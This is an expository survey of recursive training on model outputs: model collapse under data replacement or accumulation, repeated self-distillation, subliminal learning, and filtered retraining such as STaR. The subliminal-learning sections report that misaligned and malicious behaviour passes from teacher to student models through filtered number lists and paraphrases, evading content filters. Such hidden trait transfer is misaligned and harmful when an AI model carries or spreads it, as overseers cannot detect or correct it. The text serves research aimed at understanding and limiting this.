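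More data per generation also slows the loss, since each generation loses a fraction 1/n, where n is the sample size. The total loss stays finite only if these fractions have a finite sum, so the sample size must grow somewhat faster than the generation number. Chazelle and Wang reached the same kind of schedule for chains of Bayesian learners. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that the sample size must grow faster still when estimation is biased. At a fixed sample size, Suresh and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation vanishes in roughly n generations.

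### Replacing the data or adding to it

In the Gaussian loop, each generation's data replace all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that training corpora aren't replaced this way. Meta's grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and old text presumably stays when new text is added. The researchers therefore compared the results of replacing old data with the results of keeping them and adding new data.

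Estimating a single mean is enough to show the difference. Each generation produces a batch of data centred on its own estimate, and the average of batch k misses that centre by a random error eₖ. Under replacement, generation k starts from its predecessor's estimate and adds a new error, so μₖ = μₖ₋₁ + eₖ. If the first estimate has expected squared error v, the tenth has 10v. Under accumulation, generation k averages all k batches. The first k − 1 already average to μₖ₋₁, so

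μₖ = [(k − 1)μₖ₋₁ + μₖ₋₁ + eₖ]/k = μₖ₋₁ + eₖ/k.

The squared error is then v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²), which never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64 times v. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove this bound for linear regression with d inputs, T examples per batch and noise variance σ², where v = σ²d/(T − d − 1). The bound holds even though the share of real data falls to 1/k. A larger dataset alone would not be enough, because if each generation draws k fresh batches from the latest model and discards all earlier data, the error grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, slowly but without limit.

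*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) examines how generally the bound holds. It also cites a 2020 result, which predates the term "model collapse", that an estimate from synthetic data has twice the variance of an estimate from the real data used to generate it. This result describes the second generation when each generation's synthetic data replaces the data before it.

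For text, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories in simple English. Each generation of models then produced a dataset of the same size. The table gives the log loss per token on test stories.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulating | Fourth, replacing | Tenth, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
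| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

For the first model, ten generations of replacement raise perplexity from about 6 to 18. A temperature below 1 keeps the generated text closer to the most probable words, and perplexity reaches about 19,000 at a temperature of 0.3. Accumulation gives almost the same loss at either temperature.

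Part of the advantage comes from having more data, because the fourth accumulating model is trained on four times as much text as the first. When the researchers gave the replacing model a wholly synthetic dataset as large as the accumulating model's, its loss at the fourth generation was 2.18, between the other two figures. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so human writing played little direct part in the experiment. Accumulation worked less well for a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator. Its test error still rose slowly, and the faces it produced lost details such as glasses.

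Other studies also find that retaining real data changes the outcome. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses a simple statistical model of text in which training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse, but when real data is mixed in, the outcome depends on the amount of synthetic data. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) cites a similar finding by Bertrand and colleagues that repeated fine-tuning need not lead to collapse if the share of synthetic data is low enough.

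### When one per cent is too much

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. In their setting, as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, however large the training set becomes.

They too study linear regression, but with a single round of training. A share p of the examples comes from a source whose answers follow the wrong rule, and c² is the average squared gap between its answers and the correct ones. With plenty of data, the fitted rule is a weighted average of the two rules. It misses the correct one by a fraction p of the gap, which leaves a squared error of p²c². Adding the usual sampling error gives

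test error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²,

where n is now the total number of examples. Only the first term falls as n grows. Suppose σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1. With purely real data, a million examples give an error of 0.0001 and ten million give 0.00001. If 1% of the examples are synthetic, the second term alone is 0.0001, so ten million examples still leave an error of 0.00011. At 10% synthetic the floor is 0.01, a level that real data would reach with 10,000 examples.

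Labelling the synthetic examples and giving them less weight has limited benefit. As the dataset grows, the best weight for them tends to zero. In experiments on handwritten digits, the performance of small neural networks levelled off as the formula predicts. The evidence from language is weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues mixed stories generated by a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model into its original training set and found that moderate amounts slowed the improvement. They expected a plateau but had not observed one.

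The two regression results are compatible because they assume different kinds of synthetic data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' setup, the data come from an earlier model that has only sampling error. Making every batch ten times larger reduces the squared error of that model and all its successors by a factor of about ten. Dohmatob and colleagues fix c², so the error in their synthetic source stays the same however much data is collected. Real generators have both kinds of error. Beam search, low temperature and a network too small for its task all cause errors that a larger dataset won't remove. In Alemohammad and colleagues' simulations with fresh data, even a slight sampling bias eventually stopped larger datasets from helping.

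The researchers also define a healthy loop differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error stays bounded over the generations, and Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data continue to reduce it. Accumulation meets only the first criterion. In the regression example, the tenth generation has ten times as much data as the first. That much real data would have cut the error to about a tenth of its initial value, but with accumulation the error is 1.55 times that value.

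### Eight meanings of collapse

Much of the dispute over model collapse is about how to define it. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under three of them, a model collapses if its loss on real data rises catastrophically, rises at all, or rises without limit. A fourth defines collapse as variance falling towards zero, and a fifth as a change in the rate at which performance improves with more data. The other three describe changes in the distribution's shape: its peaks vanish or blur together, rare real cases disappear, or the model produces things that the real distribution never contained.

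The same result can count as collapse under some of these definitions and not others. When Alemohammad and colleagues kept the real faces in the training data and added synthetic ones each generation, the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the plateau in the same curve that accumulating data avoids collapse.

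Schaeffer and colleagues find a similar slide inside the work of Shumailov and colleagues. The *Nature* paper's theorem says that the expected squared distance between the refitted Gaussian and the original grows without bound. The shrinking variance can't be responsible, since a Gaussian with no spread at all is only a finite distance from one with the same mean. The distance grows because the mean wanders. (In any one run the mean eventually settles, as its steps shrink along with the variance, so the infinite average comes from the rare runs whose variance grew.)

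In an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment, the loss rose, fell back, and settled 12.5% to 50% above its starting point. Schaeffer and colleagues count this as collapse only in the last of the eight senses, because of the strange new text. They may be too quick to rule out the loss of rare cases. One would expect a shift towards more probable text if a model were losing its tails, although scoring generated text doesn't measure how much probability the model still gives to rare real sentences.

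Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent assessments. The position paper argues that developers can readily avoid several of the most alarming scenarios, but it takes the loss of rare cases seriously because that could harm marginalised groups most. By contrast, *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) counts any change in a model's predictions from training on its own data as forgetting, and describes this explanation as tautological. The definition is somewhat reasonable, because a model's own samples contain no new information about the world. But it counts both a harmless fluctuation and a collapse into text about jackrabbits as forgetting, without distinguishing between them.

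### Larger models and mixed corpora

By late 2025, researchers had evidence from conditions closer to commercial training. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text, both written by Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. The first kind was web pages rephrased as clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers. The second was new textbook chapters based on keywords and outlines taken from web pages.

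Rephrased text did no harm at the scales tested. When the data budget was large, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. Textbooks alone did notably worse, as did a mixture that was two thirds textbook, but a mixture that was one third textbook overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%. A larger generator did not reliably help. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion model and sometimes worse.

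Kang and colleagues also fitted curves to estimate the loss that each mixture would approach with unlimited data and model size. Every mixture with synthetic text had a lower projected limit than web text alone, whereas the formula of Dohmatob and colleagues predicts a higher one. But the formula assumes that the real training data match the test data. Kang and colleagues trained on unfiltered web pages and tested on a varied collection that included books and Wikipedia, so their natural data were also an imperfect match. The web text's word frequencies were closer to the test set's than the synthetic text's were, so a closer match in vocabulary does not explain the benefit of adding synthetic text.

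The contrast between rephrasing and textbooks fits the theory better. A rephraser works from a real document, so much of what the next model learns still comes from a person, whereas a textbook written from an outline takes most of its content from the generator. The experiment covers only one round, and the generator was not an earlier version of the models trained on its output. It therefore can't show what would happen if the 3-billion-parameter models rewrote the web to train their successors, and those successors did the same.

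### Whether the drift amounts to seeking low loss

In all the recursive loops, later models train on earlier models' outputs as if they were ordinary text or images. In unfiltered retraining, no step favours a model for how its outputs affect the next dataset. Each model fits the data it is given, and sampling and fitting errors move later models away from the original. Shumailov and colleagues did use a score to choose the starting model for later generations, but they computed it on real Wikipedia text, which the candidates' outputs could not affect.

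As the Gaussian narrows, its samples become easier to predict. When the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, the average log loss on fresh samples from the model has dropped by 0.5, and at 0.7% it has dropped by 2.5. Later generations of the OPT-125m models likewise produced text to which the original model assigned higher probability. Someone who saw only the training losses might therefore object that the result looks like a search for low loss, with each generation making the next one's training data easier to predict.

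An unlimited supply of samples separates the two explanations. With σ now the current generation's standard deviation, let s = log σ be the parameter that training adjusts. The average log loss of a model with parameter a on data from a model with parameter b is, up to a constant,

L(a, b) = a + ½e^(2(b − a)).

When a and b both equal s, the gradient of fitting is 1 − 1 = 0 and the gradient of influence is 1. Retraining follows only the gradient of fitting, so with unlimited samples the Gaussian does not change, whatever its width. A procedure that also followed the gradient of influence would keep narrowing the distribution, and more data would not slow the narrowing. The collapse in the Gaussian loop weakens as n grows, as expected if sampling noise caused it.

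The drift can also be towards greater uncertainty. The chain of Bayesian learners that each started from the prior drifted towards even odds, where a toss is hardest to predict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list collapse to uniformity among the phenomena called model collapse, and the OPT-125m models produced a growing tail of improbable text alongside the probable text. In the Gaussian loop, the variance tends to zero because a run can drift away from any other value, but at zero there is no sampling noise to move it.

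The objection does identify a danger in how people evaluate such models. Suppose a developer runs twenty of these Gaussian loops for 100 generations and keeps the one with the lowest loss on its own latest data. This will usually be the loop whose Gaussian has narrowed most. As with the agency that compared two published forecasters, this selection makes the whole procedure consequence-dependent, although no individual training step has changed. Scoring all twenty on real data that none of them produced would remove the advantage of narrowing.

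## Self-distillation and what passes from teacher to student

When a model is trained on samples of an earlier model's output, rare events are lost if they happen not to be sampled. Distillation can avoid this loss by training the new model to match the earlier model's probabilities directly. But repeated rounds of distillation still change the model, and a model can pick up traits from its predecessor that nobody can find in the training data.

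### Probabilities as targets

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of an already trained model, the teacher. Given a photograph, the teacher might assign probabilities of 0.70 to cat, 0.25 to lynx and 0.05 to dog. The student learns to reproduce all three numbers, whereas ordinary training would use only the recorded label "cat". The student is often smaller than the teacher and needs less computation to run. In self-distillation, the two have the same design, and the teacher may be an earlier copy of the student. When the models are language models, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token of a text.

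Write p(y) for the teacher's probability of label y and s(y) for the student's. The loss on one input is

−Σ p(y) log s(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log(p(y)/s(y)).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the student. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when s = p and positive otherwise, so the loss is minimized only when the student's distribution matches the teacher's. This is the strict propriety of the log loss again, with the teacher's distribution replacing the true one.

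The teacher's errors are part of the target. Take the ten coin tosses with seven heads, for which the posterior probability of heads was 0.667. A teacher that fits the tosses exactly forecasts 0.70, and so does a student that matches it. The student can land closer to the posterior only if something besides the match affects it, such as limited capacity or regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler or more moderate functions). Suppose it minimises

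(θ − 0.70)² + 0.2(θ − 0.5)².

The minimum is at (0.70 + 0.1)/1.2 = 0.667, so the penalty has the same effect as the prior. But a second student trained on the first in the same way ends at 0.639, a third ends at 0.616, and later students approach 0.5. This happens because each round applies the prior again without any new tosses.

### From overfitting to underfitting

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, worked out how repeated self-distillation changes a fitted function. In earlier experiments, self-distilled classifiers were often more accurate on new data than their teachers, which was puzzling because the student receives no new information about the task.

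In their setup, each round finds the function with the smallest penalty whose average squared error on the targets is at most a tolerance ε. Its predictions become the targets for the next round. Any list of predictions is a sum of fixed patterns, and a round of fitting multiplies the amount of pattern k by

dₖ/(dₖ + c).

Here dₖ is large for patterns that are penalized lightly, typically the smooth ones, and c is the strength of the penalty at that tolerance. Every factor is below one, and the patterns with small dₖ shrink fastest. As the targets shrink, c tends to rise. Eventually the targets are so small that the zero function is within the tolerance, and the solution collapses to it.

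A simplified model with c fixed and only two patterns shows why the early rounds can help. Each fit multiplies the first pattern by 0.9 and the second by 0.5. The truth contains one unit of the first pattern and none of the second, but label noise has added half a unit of the second.

| Stage | First pattern | Second pattern | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 1 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
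| Ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.073 |
| First self-distillation | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.052 |
| Second | 0.73 | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| Third | 0.66 | 0.031 | 0.119 |
| Ninth | 0.35 | 0.0005 | 0.424 |

The first student has a lower error than its teacher because the fit removes noise faster than signal. In later rounds there is little noise left to remove, and the lost signal adds more error than the removed noise takes away. A stronger penalty in a single fit would not do as well. The factors 0.9 and 0.5 correspond to dₖ values of 9 and 1 with c = 1, and no choice of c brings the error of a single fit below about 0.060. Mobahi and colleagues make the related point that early stopping, which they treat as a looser tolerance, does not sharpen the contrast between patterns the way repeated multiplication does.

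"Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space" tests repeated self-distillation on eleven noisy points from a sine wave. The fit improved at first, then became too flat, and the solution collapsed after four fits. The paper also reports more than ten rounds of self-distillation with neural networks that classify small photographs. Accuracy on the original training labels dropped over the rounds, while accuracy on new images rose and then fell. The theory strictly covers only squared loss and, at best, very wide networks, but the networks in the experiments showed a similar pattern with log loss.

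The penalty causes the shrinkage in this loop. No sampling takes place, so a larger sample would not stop the shrinkage as it does for the refitted Gaussian. If the tolerance is zero, c is zero, every factor is one, and each student reproduces its teacher.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

More recent methods add the information that plain self-distillation lacks. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), one language model serves as both student and teacher. The student is given a mathematics problem and generates an answer. The teacher is given the same problem and a reference solution, but it only supplies next-token probabilities at each token of the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method is called on-policy self-distillation because the student trains on text it generated itself. The researchers freeze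 the teacher's parameters at their initial values, which they found made training more stable.

They tested it on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The table gives percentage scores averaged over three sets of competition problems.

| Model size | Before | Fine-tuned on the solutions | Reinforcement learning, best | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
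| 8 billion | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |

The reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers and used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens per problem. Self-distillation used far fewer tokens, with one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem. Its gain in accuracy is less certain, because the "best" columns report the highest test scores reached during training, which inflates the results of both methods. At step 100, the 4-billion-parameter model was just 0.2 points above its starting score, and only the smallest model improved by a wide margin. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) extends the design to other languages.

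The student isn't given the solution, so on a new problem it can at best match the teacher's probabilities averaged over the solutions that might accompany the problem. This average can be better than the model's original prediction because the solutions came from outside the model. Zhao and colleagues note that a more powerful model wrote them.

Although the teacher is frozen, the student's outputs affect its training targets, because they determine which partial answers the teacher evaluates. The student could therefore lower its loss by writing answers on which it already agrees with the teacher, even if they are unhelpful. The method does not follow the gradient towards such answers, because it treats the student's text as fixed and adjusts only the probabilities at each position. A variant scores each token by how much more probable it is under the teacher than under the student, and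 this score also covers only that token. If the score also included agreement on all later tokens, training would favour text that leads to easy targets, and would then be consequence-dependent.

### Owls in the numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, the researchers instruct the teacher that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every output that contains anything but numbers and separators. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on what remains, usually 10,000 examples. The researchers then ask the student what its favourite animal is, wording the question in many different ways.

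*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student through lists of numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations. Transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

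Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary prose can carry a preference when its meaning is fixed in advance. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95 out of 1. They trained students on these paraphrases and compared them with students of a teacher that had no such instruction. Preference for the teacher's animal was 19.1 points higher for dolphins, 11.1 points higher for eagles, and 2 to 3 points higher for elephants and wolves. The increase for owls was not statistically significant.

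They then had the teachers paraphrase insults to their own favourite animals, for example that dolphins are vicious bullies. The effect hardly changed, at 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Another model checked the paraphrases, and the researchers read the ones it flagged. They found softened or reversed criticism in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases they had kept. However, they did not have people check the faithfulness of paraphrases that were not flagged, and they used the insults only for the two animals with the largest effects. The result is good evidence against relying on content filters, but it comes from one model and one kind of trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that such experiments cannot show whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept of the animal.

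### One step of imitation

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and teacher start from the same parameters, a small enough imitation step on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own loss (as formulated in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

The argument for small changes is short. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the model's outputs on number tasks respond to its parameters. The teacher's number outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step on the squared difference changes the student's parameters by δ = αJᵀJΔ, where α is positive, and so

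Δ · δ = α‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points against the teacher's. If Δ was a gradient descent step on a loss for liking owls, the student's step lowers that loss, or leaves it unchanged if JΔ is zero, which would mean that the numbers carried no trace of the trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives the one-step case in a similar way.

Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, both starting at zero. Its preference for owls is 3a, and its output on a number task is a + 2b. Training on owls raises the teacher's a to 0.1, so its preference is 0.3 and its number output is 0.1. Gradient descent on the number task then moves a student from zero to a = 0.02 and b = 0.04, where its number output matches the teacher's. The student's preference for owls is now 0.06, a fifth of the teacher's. If the student were a different network whose number output was −a + 2b, it would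 match the teacher at a = −0.02 and b = 0.04, and its preference for owls would fall to −0.06.

The theorem guarantees little about a full training run. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats it as valid only near the shared starting point, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the alignment isn't guaranteed to last for many steps. The theorem also assumes that the teacher got its trait through training. A teacher that was only given an instruction has the same parameters as the student, so Δ is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

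Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. When they removed the vector while the teacher generated numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait, but adding the vector without the instruction did transfer the trait. The students learned a similar vector, which affects both answers about animals and choices of numbers. Its effect on numbers is specific to the model, which would explain why number lists transfer traits poorly between different models.

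### Is low-rank fine-tuning to blame?

Most experiments with open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and learns a small correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank limits how complex it can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that LoRA produces the effect. Their Qwen2.5 model named cats in 9.5% of answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favored cats, the share was 39% at rank 8, 12% at rank 32 and 1% at rank 256. For eagles, the share was 5% before training, 72% after training at rank 128 and 7% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models.

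Two later studies contradict the stronger claim. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that with enough data the bias appears at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning, although under full fine-tuning the student of a teacher biased toward dogs needed a million examples. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports transfer under full fine-tuning, in a 160-million-parameter model. Low rank seems to let a student acquire the trait from far less data, but it isn't the cause. The paraphrase study can't help settle this because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

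Tang and colleagues also show that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any control student did, and the median increase among these was 35 points. When the two models had different initial weights and had seen their training data in different orders, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Part of the signal lay in how often the teacher used each number. Artificial lists that copied only those frequencies preserved 40–92% of the transfer in the small models, but only 5–36% in a larger family. The strongest results between different small models often required long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

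On-policy distillation also passed on preferences, even though the students trained on their own text, which the researchers had screened for animal words. Much of the signal came from the probabilities that the teacher gave to animal words, which screening the text does not remove. In one set of tests, excluding 43 animal-name tokens from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it when the teacher and student had the same base model.

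Developers may be able to limit transfer without finding its source. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, restrict the student's movement along a direction associated with the trait. In one test, this reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues repeated the number experiment along a chain of models. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model until it named owls in every answer, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers it generated, another fresh copy on that student's numbers, and so on for ten generations. Across three chains, the share of answers that named owls fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never named owls in 300 answers.

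Each student starts from the original model, much as each Bayesian learner in a chain starts from the prior, so the students' preferences should gradually return to those of the original model. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait eventually vanishes or settles at a low level.

The trait also depended on context. Without the default instruction that had been present throughout training, the tenth-generation students never named owls, but their activations were still shifted in the direction that training on owls had produced in the teachers. Adding a student's own shift to the original model made that model name owls in 19% of answers, even without the default instruction. Nief and colleagues saw the same dependence in behaviour. Their rank-8 cat student named cats in 39% of answers with the instruction it had trained under and in 2.6% with no instruction.

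### Persistence without a reward

In all these experiments the student is trained on the teacher's outputs, but in the number and paraphrase studies no step selects outputs for their effect on the student. The filters check only format or faithfulness. Gradient descent moves the student towards whatever the teacher wrote, and the derivation works for any Δ, so a dislike of owls could pass on in the same way. A trait persists because the outputs carry it, and when some of it is lost along the chain, nothing in the training restores it.

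The training record includes the number lists as correct continuations but doesn't identify their source as a model that prefers owls. Labelling the source might confine the trait to text with that label, since students already associate traits with the instruction they were trained under. But the hidden shift in the tenth-generation students suggests that a label could suppress the behaviour without removing its cause.

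Selection would occur if someone chose teachers by how their outputs affect students. If a developer trained ten candidate teachers, distilled a student from each, and kept the teacher whose student resembled it most, a teacher with a quirk that transmits well would have an advantage, even if the quirk were useless. Repeated rounds would favour such quirks, as would adjusting a teacher by gradient descent to increase the resemblance. Vo and colleagues made a similar selection on a small scale. To obtain chains they could study, they chose two of their three starting teachers because a large share of those teachers' outputs survived the filter. They warn that the decay rates therefore do not describe a randomly chosen teacher.

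Reinforcement learning comes closer to rewarding a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trains on its own outputs, which a judge model scores, and the student can pick up the judge's hidden trait from the scores alone. Those scores depend on the text the judge sees, not on its later effects. The procedure would depend on those effects if a developer trained new judges on the students' outputs and kept the students that those judges scored highest.

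## Reasoning traces and other outputs filtered before retraining

A student that matches its teacher's probabilities also copies the teacher's mistakes. Developers can instead check a model's outputs and retrain only on those that pass. Checking against something outside the model, such as the correct answer to a problem, adds information, so retraining on filtered outputs can improve a model, while retraining on unfiltered outputs usually degrades it. Filtering also favors some outputs over others, and what the filter measures determines whether this makes training consequence-dependent.

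### STaR

Language models often answer hard questions better if they first write out their reasoning, a text known as a rationale. Rationales written by people are expensive, but datasets of questions with bare answers are common. The Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *STaR*, turns the second kind of data into the first. It starts with a pretrained model, a set of questions and answers, and a handful of worked examples, and then repeats five steps:

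1. The current model reads the worked examples and writes a rationale and an answer for every question.
2. A program keeps each rationale whose answer matches the recorded one.
3. Where the model failed, the program gives it the correct answer as a hint and asks again. If the new rationale ends in the correct answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on all the rationales kept in this round.
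5. The fine-tuned model becomes the current model.

Without hints, the model trains only on questions it can already solve, and progress stops when it solves no new ones. On addition problems, the version without hints had to become good at adding numbers of one length before it made progress on the next, while the version with hints learned several lengths at once.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, STaR reached 72.5%. The same model fine-tuned to answer directly reached 60.0%, and a version of GPT-3 thirty times larger reached 73.0%. On addition, STaR scored 89.5% after 16 rounds, against 76.3% for training without rationales. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the scores were 10.7% and 5.8%.

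These numbers are out of date, since current models solve nearly all of GSM8K. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) lists several methods from that year that adopted the loop. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, like the method Zhao and colleagues compared with self-distillation. This approach is closely related to STaR, because a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one removes failed attempts from the gradient, much as STaR's filter removes them from the dataset.

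The filter checks only the answer, so bad reasoning can pass by luck. Suppose half of a model's rationales are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half are guesses. Guesses then make up a sixth of the surviving rationales on questions with five options, and a third on yes-or-no questions. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at a higher temperature led to more right answers with wrong reasoning, and that the model's written working for addition became meaningless. Some CommonsenseQA rationales had a fault unrelated to luck: they merely asserted that the chosen answer had the property the question asked about. Such rationales pass whenever the answer is right, so further rounds of filtering would not remove them.

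### Filtering as multiplication

Let p(r) be the probability that a model writes rationale r, and w(r) the probability that r passes the filter. Among a large number of attempts, the share of survivors with rationale r is

p′(r) = p(r)w(r) / Σ p(s)w(s),

where the sum runs over all rationales s. Filtering multiplies each probability by a weight, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one again. A model that fits the survivors perfectly ends up with the probabilities p′.

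This formula is Bayes' rule with prior p when w(r) is the probability that rationale r leads to the recorded answer. Suppose rationales A, B and C have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and lead to the recorded answer with probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Rounds of filtering | A | B | C | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0 | 0.786 |
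| 2 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.842 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.921 |

One round gives the exact posterior over rationales given the answer. The second round uses that posterior as its prior and applies the same evidence again. After t rounds the probabilities are proportional to p(r)w(r)ᵗ, which would be the right posterior after t independent successes, but the record contains only one. In the self-distillation example with ten coin tosses, each round instead applied the prior again without new tosses.

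The error is easier to see when the rationales are rival explanations of a recorded fact, such as a wet road. Suppose A is rain, which always wets the road, B is a street-cleaning lorry, which wets it half the time, and C is a cloudy day without rain. Given one observation of a wet road, the probability of rain is 0.571. After three rounds of filtering and retraining, the model's probability of rain is 0.842, even though no one has made a new observation of the road.

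The last column rises towards 1, which suits a developer who only wants right answers. Using the original p as the prior in every round keeps the posterior as the target, while using the previous round's result makes the loop maximise success.

STaR is of the second kind, even though it starts each fine-tuning run from the original model's parameters. The latest model generates the rationales, so the training data already reflect the earlier rounds of filtering. A model that fit those data perfectly would make the same predictions whatever parameters it started from, though a short fine-tuning run leaves some of the original model's behavior in place. To keep the posterior as the target, a developer would have to sample from the original model in every round or correct for the difference between the original and latest models.

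STaR also departs from the formula in other ways. It takes roughly the model's most probable rationale instead of sampling rationales in proportion to their probability. The hinted rationales come from a different distribution again, since what a model writes when told the answer need not match the posterior given by Bayes' rule. The program then deletes the hint, so the rationale appears in the training data as if the model had reached the answer unaided.

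### Self-generated samples with a fixed target

In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) train on a model's own outputs but keep the posterior as the target. Computing the posterior over all possible rationales is infeasible, so they train a second model to sample from it. This is called amortised inference because the computation used in training is spread over all later questions.

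They start with two copies of a language model and freeze one. The frozen copy supplies a score for each rationale: the probability of writing it multiplied by the probability of then giving the recorded answer. In the example, A scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and B scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The other copy, the sampler, learns to write each rationale with probability q proportional to its score R. A simplified version of the loss compares two rationales at a time:

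(log[q(A)/q(B)] − log[R(A)/R(B)])².

The loss is zero when q(A)/q(B) = 4/3, which gives the posterior probabilities 0.571 and 0.429. If the sampler had instead drifted to 0.842 and 0.158, as after three rounds of filtering, the ratio would be 16/3 and the loss (log 4)² ≈ 1.92, so training would move the sampler back. The training examples include the sampler's current outputs, more random versions of them, and stored outputs from earlier in training. These outputs affect which rationales the loss compares but not the correct ratio, which depends only on the frozen copy.

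Hu and colleagues tested this on sums and differences of several numbers, using GPT-J and a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. They supplied 50 worked solutions and 1,000 problems with only the final answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers (none in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
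| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| Sampling from the posterior | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

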